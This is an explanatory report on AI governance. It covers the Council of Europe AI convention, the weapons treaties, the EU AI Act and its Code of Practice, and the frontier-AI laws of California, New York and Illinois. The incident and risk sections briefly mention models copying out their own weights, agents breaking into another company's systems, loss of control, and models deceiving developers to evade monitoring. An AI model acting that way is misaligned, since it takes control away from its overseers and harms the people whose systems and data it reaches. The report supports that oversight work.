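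If a government neglects its duties under the AI convention, the others can raise the matter at the conference of the parties or try to negotiate. The convention gives no court jurisdiction over disputes and provides for no inspections or fines. Any party can withdraw on a little over three months' notice. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is similar, but it requires a review meeting every three years, while the AI convention sets no interval and leaves the conference to write its own procedures.

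A stronger sanction might come indirectly through the European Court of Human Rights, which already gives binding judgments against the 46 member states. The court often consults other treaties when it interprets the older European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI principles to help develop its case law. A citizen could then win a case partly because of the AI convention, although the judgment would rest on the older convention and would be against a state.

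### Article 3 and the private companies

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct how the negotiators decided whom the treaty should cover. The European Commission wanted it to apply to private companies by default, with states free to opt out, arguing that a system can violate someone's rights whoever runs it. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration lacked the authority to promise one. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The EU also had reason to accept it, because European companies would face the AI Act anyway and the Commission cared more about getting the United States to sign.

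Under Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe treaty, a party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), it must "address" the risks from all other private activity and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

Hoxtell describes this as excluding most private-sector activity, which is a slight overstatement. A party may not ignore companies, and it must report what it does about them. But the Explanatory Report confirms that new legislation is not necessarily needed and that voluntary measures can suffice. A government could conceivably cite a pledge like the one at Seoul as meeting a binding treaty obligation. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted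 that the text did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

The declarations filed so far show how much discretion parties have over how they address private actors. In its declaration, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the EU undertakes to use the AI Act to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The treaty permits both approaches, and either party may amend its declaration at any time.

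The treaty has further exceptions for national security, defence and research. The United States wanted broader coverage of national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials thought that a treaty covering security agencies would keep out governments unwilling to restrain their own, such as China's. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. A party therefore need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though other international law still governs them. If an intelligence service and a hospital use the same model, the treaty still covers the hospital's use.

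| What a developer does | What Article 3 requires of a party |
|---|---|
| Researches or trains a system not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Runs a system on behalf of a public authority | Apply the treaty |
| Offers a system to private customers | Address the risks, by the method in the party's declaration |
| Works on protecting national security interests | Nothing under this treaty |
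| Works on national defence | Nothing under this treaty |

### What a frontier developer would have to do

The convention does not directly impose duties on developers. Suppose it were in force, and a company trained a frontier model, used it internally for four months and then sold access to it. In the EU, the company would have to do what the AI Act and other EU laws already require. In a country with a declaration like Ukraine's, its duties would depend on measures the government has not yet specified. In the United States, it would have no duties under the treaty unless the country ratified it, which Hoxtell considers highly unlikely under President Trump.

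It is unclear whether the treaty covers the four months of internal use. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", and the treaty does not settle whether giving a company's own staff access counts as making a system available. If it doesn't, a model could write code and run experiments for months under the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents break out and reach other people's data, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, might meet that condition. According to the Explanatory Report, once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply too, which gives a careful company some reason to keep records from the beginning.

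Ratification changes little today for a company selling in Europe. It could make the AI Act's core requirements slightly harder to remove, because the EU would still need some way to carry out its treaty duties.

### Not yet in force

The treaty cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). After Albania signed on 15 June, the treaty had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed the same 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), one ratification and no date of entry into force.

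The EU counts as one of the five required ratifications, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because only its 27 members belong to the Council, not the EU itself. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four suitable states had ratified on 5 December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

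Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), for example, was updated in August 2025 to say that Britain, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. More than a year later, the Dutch database showed no ratification by Britain, Norway or Moldova and did not list France as a separate signatory. Stoyanova (2025) also found that no state had ratified the treaty.

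China is not a signatory and took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

### The weapons conventions

Older treaties that never mention AI already cover some of the worst things a person might do with it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies regardless of method, so a state that designed a pathogen for a weapon with the help of a frontier model would be in breach. Article IV also requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory, which extends the ban to private individuals through national criminal law.

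The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a broader rule on assistance, which bars parties from ever helping "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty forbids. Parties must also impose the same prohibitions on people in their territory and on their nationals abroad. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as assistance with those attempts.

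The treaties are difficult to apply to a company whose chatbot explains a dangerous procedure to a stranger. The company is subject only to the national laws that implement them, and those laws generally require knowledge or intent. The American statute on biological weapons, for instance, applies to someone who "knowingly" develops such a weapon or "knowingly" assists a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The stranger may be guilty under such a law, but a developer that sold a general-purpose product and tried to block such requests almost certainly isn't, even if its safeguards were poor.

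The duty to "prevent" in Article IV could reasonably be read as obliging governments to make developers test their models and restrict dangerous answers, but the convention doesn't specify such measures and has no inspectorate to insist on them. Negotiations to create a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They routinely visit declared chemical sites and compare the chemicals and records there with what the government has reported. These routine inspections don't cover data centres.

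### Harm across a border

Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, also limits what a government may let people do on its territory. In the classic case, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, ordered it to pay compensation, and prescribed controls on the smelter's emissions.

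In 1949, the International Court of Justice stated a more general rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Under this standard, which lawyers call due diligence, a government must take the steps that could reasonably be expected of it to prevent harm, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

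Applied to AI, this could let a country bring a claim against the state where a developer is based even if the two have signed no AI treaty, which the other instruments do not allow. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model's weights, and criminals in another use the model to shut down hospitals in a third. The injured government would have to prove that the company's home state knew or should have known of the danger, that it had the means to reduce it, and that reasonable action would have made a difference. Each of these is harder to prove than at Trail, where the source of the pollution was easy to identify. The criminals might have managed with a different model, and the home government may know nothing about a model's abilities unless its own law requires the developer to report them.

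The voluntary pledges could be useful evidence in such a case. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration would struggle to argue that catastrophic misuse was unforeseeable, and the safety frameworks from Seoul give some idea of which precautions are reasonable. But the declaration shows general awareness of a risk, which is weaker evidence than Albania's knowledge of a particular minefield.

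States also disagree about whether the duty binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that it does, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule. The company has no obligations under this branch of law, and its victims depend on their own government to bring the claim. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and neither country accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. A case against either would need its consent or an existing treaty that gives the court authority over the dispute.

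## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and, unlike the voluntary pledges, it carries fines. Lawmakers adopted it on 13 June 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Most of the Act deals with AI systems for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. The rules for frontier models are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators settled that chapter late, after ChatGPT had shown that a single model could end up in many products.

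The duties in that chapter began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, collected information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make a model comply with the rules if they put it on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, but a model released in September 2025 had to comply from release. The extension matters less every month because developers replace their leading models quickly.

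### Which models have systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

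Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model enters the category if tests and benchmarks show that its capabilities are high enough, and the law presumes they are once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate.

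The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more unremarkable models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

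*Article 52* requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The model from the first section, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 104 days, would cross the threshold after about 29 days. But a company that has planned the run and booked the chips knows that it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks probably begin before training does. The Commission should therefore hear of a new frontier model months before the public does.

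The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If it can't prove this, the model stays in the category. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

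### Documentation, testing, incidents and security

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current wording of the main duties. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, however modest. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
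- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and the main information about it, can skip the first two. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most capable models. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". Finally, they must provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

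These four duties fill less than half a page and leave open how much cybersecurity is adequate and how soon "without undue delay" is. It is also unclear how far the duties apply before a model is placed on the EU market. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, but a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on that market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point.

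### Companies outside Europe

Under Article 2 of the Act as adopted, the rules bind anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based, where it trained the model or where its servers are. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public download site as placing it on the market, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights on a site open to Europeans has the same duties as OpenAI or Mistral.

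A provider established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Under Article 54, the representative keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, which gives the Commission a contact within the EU. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

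### The Code of Practice

The EU filled in much of the missing detail with the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk, and it turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

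The company first writes a safety framework, the document developers promised at Seoul. It must have the framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If the company in the example notified the Commission two weeks into its training run, it would need the framework by the end of the sixth week, with about two months of training left. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and review the framework at least once a year after release.

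Every framework must address four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, here meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

That last definition is closer to the UN panel's looser definition than to the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The company must also look for other risks its model might pose.

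For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one must be a tier its model has not yet reached. In cyber offence, for instance, a low tier might be the ability to find known kinds of flaw in small programs, and a high tier the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided. In its framework, the company sets out the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

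The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. As under the Seoul promise, the company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them, but it must now justify its choices to an authority that can investigate.

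The code requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market and after significant changes. During training and internal use, it requires lighter tests, many of them automated, at trigger points that the company chooses. The example company could comply with the code by running only these lighter tests during the four months when it uses its model only internally, as long as the results gave no cause for concern.

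The company must also meet a minimum security standard: it must be able to keep out a group of roughly ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to one million euros and no inside access. It must also guard against insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights out. It has to protect against government spies only if it expects them to target it. These rules do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

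### The model report and outside testing

By the time the model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It also covers how the company has used the model to build or check other models, and its plans for the next six months. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main justification at once. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

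Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must have enough time and access to do so, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes outside testing as an answer to the long-standing complaint that companies evaluate their own models.

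A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, which is a sensible exception for minor versions. The second is when the company searched early for qualified testers and found none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, so companies may well need the second exception quite often.

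After release, the company must give some independent researchers free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for what they publish. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which depend on the kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
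|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting a hacked network, probably because an intrusion or a power cut can still be spreading, and a quick warning helps others contain it.

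The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can submit its analysis of the causes later, and it sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The deadlines are less useful for open-weight models, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may learn of an incident from news reports.

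### Who signed, and what refusal changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The safety chapter probably doesn't concern them, because it matters only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk category. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach".

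Meta refused to sign any part of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory either. This gap matters because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

Meta and the Chinese developers have the same duties under the Act as everyone else, but because they have not signed the code, they cannot use it to show that they comply. They must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission to assess them. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) described the difference between signatories and other companies as one of legal certainty. Companies outside the code can also expect more requests for information, according to the Commission's guidelines. When the Commission sets a fine, it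 must take into account any commitments made under the code.

However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking it is not automatically illegal either. If a signatory misses the five-day deadline, it has broken a voluntary promise, but the Commission would still have to show that it reported with "undue delay" under Article 55. In practice, a company would find it hard to argue that a period it had agreed to in advance was unreasonable. Formal European standards will eventually give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance, which the code does not provide.

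### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, whereas national regulators enforce the EU's data protection law. Some of those regulators are short of money, and they are inconsistent with one another. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the Commission's new powers build on each other.

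The AI Office can demand documents and information from any provider. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require access to the model through the provider's API or to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. As a last resort, it can require the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw the model or recall it. Officials may hold a formal dialogue with the provider before requiring these measures. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

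The fines are in the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the calculation is:

0.03 × €20,000,000,000 = €600,000,000

The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 100 million euros could in theory be fined 15% of that. These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. Before fining a company, it must also hear the company's side and find that the breach was intentional or negligent. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

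The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. The official text does not contain the lower maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros that Christoph gives for these violations. A lower maximum could make it cheaper for a company with something to hide to stay silent.

The AI Office intends to try informal dialogue with companies before it turns to fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they fail. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also suggests a slow start. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but it imposed its first fine under the law, 120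 million euros on X, only in December 2025.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, because the technical standards companies needed and the national bodies meant to check the systems were not ready on time.

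| Rules | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
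| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The AI Act's delay therefore doesn't postpone the rules for frontier models, but it does affect some products that use them. For example, if an employer screens applicants with software built on a frontier model, the model's developer already has to manage systemic risks, but the high-risk rules for the screening software won't apply until December 2027.

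The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, which now includes supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a frontier laboratory, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Too heavy for European firms?

Many European companies think the Act is too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, including those for general-purpose models. The Omnibus partly supports their view, because lawmakers acknowledged in its preamble that the burden of the high-risk rules has been "heavier than expected". But they did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

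The Commission replies that very few firms have to meet the frontier rules. Under its guidelines, a company that adapts another firm's model becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary customisation needs. The Commission's *General FAQ* argues that the vast majority of developers can therefore build on existing models without an excessive burden. Smaller companies can also write shorter model reports, and American competitors have the same duties when they sell in Europe.

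This reply is mostly convincing for the frontier rules. A company that can spend tens of millions of euros on a training run can afford to test the model, and Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the pause. The reply is weaker for a young European company that has just crossed the threshold, because it needs a compliance team that Google already has, and the fixed fine of 15 million euros would hurt it much more.

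### Too small to enforce the rules?

Christoph argues that the AI Office has too few staff for its task. The unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small, and qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A model report for a single frontier model can contain hundreds of pages of test results, and reviewers need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

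The European Commission says it has the structures and skills it needs. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) cites the Scientific Panel and a new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. These channels could help a small office a great deal, because an insider can tell officials which document to ask for.

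But the panel first met only in summer 2026, and its members advise the office rather than replace permanent staff. The Omnibus says the Commission should give the office adequate money and enough permanent experts to enforce the rules effectively and in reasonable time. It gives no figures and leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

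## American state laws and federal action without a federal statute

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. An American state can legislate on almost anything that happens in its territory unless federal law overrides it. These three states have more than 70 million people combined, so a company that wants customers across the country can hardly avoid doing business in them.

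In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the threshold survived because state legislators had already begun to copy it.

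### How three states reached nearly the same law

California enacted a frontier-AI law on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the next bill, SB 53, as a weaker sequel to SB 1047 that tries to put that advice into law.

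An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final version dropped the requirement. A California Assembly committee said the 2030 date would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

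New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendments, which became law in March 2026, dropped the ban. They also replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2025 version set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

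Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

### The three laws compared

The table below shows the duties of "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. It is based on the texts themselves: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

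| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
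| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The example model from the first section falls below the states' compute threshold. If the company instead trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the total would be

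6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

and all three states' laws would apply. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 afterwards also qualifies. Companies that only build products on somebody else's model are outside the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, and the other two states define a frontier developer in much the same way.

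A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, publish basic information about each model it releases, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could therefore ignore the reporting deadline without risking the fines in the table.

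A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside testers and the protection of unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, whereas the promises made at Seoul could not be enforced in court.

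As at Seoul, though, the company sets its own thresholds and safeguards and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer about to breach one of its own limits could loosen the limit, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. These laws give no official in any of the three states the power to block a release because the model is too dangerous.

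### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

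- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

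Because of the words "without meaningful human oversight", the law may not treat the damage from a cyberattack as catastrophic, however large it is, if criminals direct the attack themselves and use a model to write the code. The agency's account of recent attacks in Britain mostly fits that description. The limit to a single incident excludes harm that builds up, such as ten thousand modest frauds that together cost more than a billion dollars. The definition also leaves out large-scale manipulation, which developers have to assess under the EU's code.

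### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

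Only the last item, on deception, can alert the authorities to a danger before anyone is hurt. SB 53 would not require a company to report the theft of its best model until someone had been harmed with it, whereas the EU's code requires a report within five days. Even under the deception rule, the company decides whether what its engineers saw shows a "materially increased" risk, and a company with a launch coming up has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

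California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The reasonable-belief trigger makes it harder for a company to put off the deadline by continuing to investigate.

In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York they go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency and attorney general. All three states keep the reports out of public records and instead publish an anonymised annual summary, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois.

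### Models that a company keeps to itself

The state laws deal more explicitly with internal deployment than the EU's AI Act does. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use. But the company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

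SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these internal risks. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. If the company in the example used its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model internally for four months before giving customers access, it would normally send at least one summary in that time on a quarterly schedule. New York requires the same summaries, but a developer needs the agreement of the state's office to use a different schedule.

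The word "any" weakens this duty because the office gets a summary only of what the company has assessed. SB 53 prescribes no tests, and it gives officials no right to read the full assessment or examine the model. How much the state learns will therefore probably depend on how thorough and forthcoming each developer is.

New York also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their main owners and paying their share of the new office's costs. The penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day. Registration had opened by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office cannot refuse a company because its model is unsafe, so registration is not a full licence. The office's power to write further reporting rules may matter more, since it could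 ask for better information without new legislation.

### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

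California's statute already contained the anonymous reporting channel that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an Illinois addition. In both states, the special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on general whistleblower law.

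### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the version of the bill that the state senate passed, the auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

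The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking copies. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

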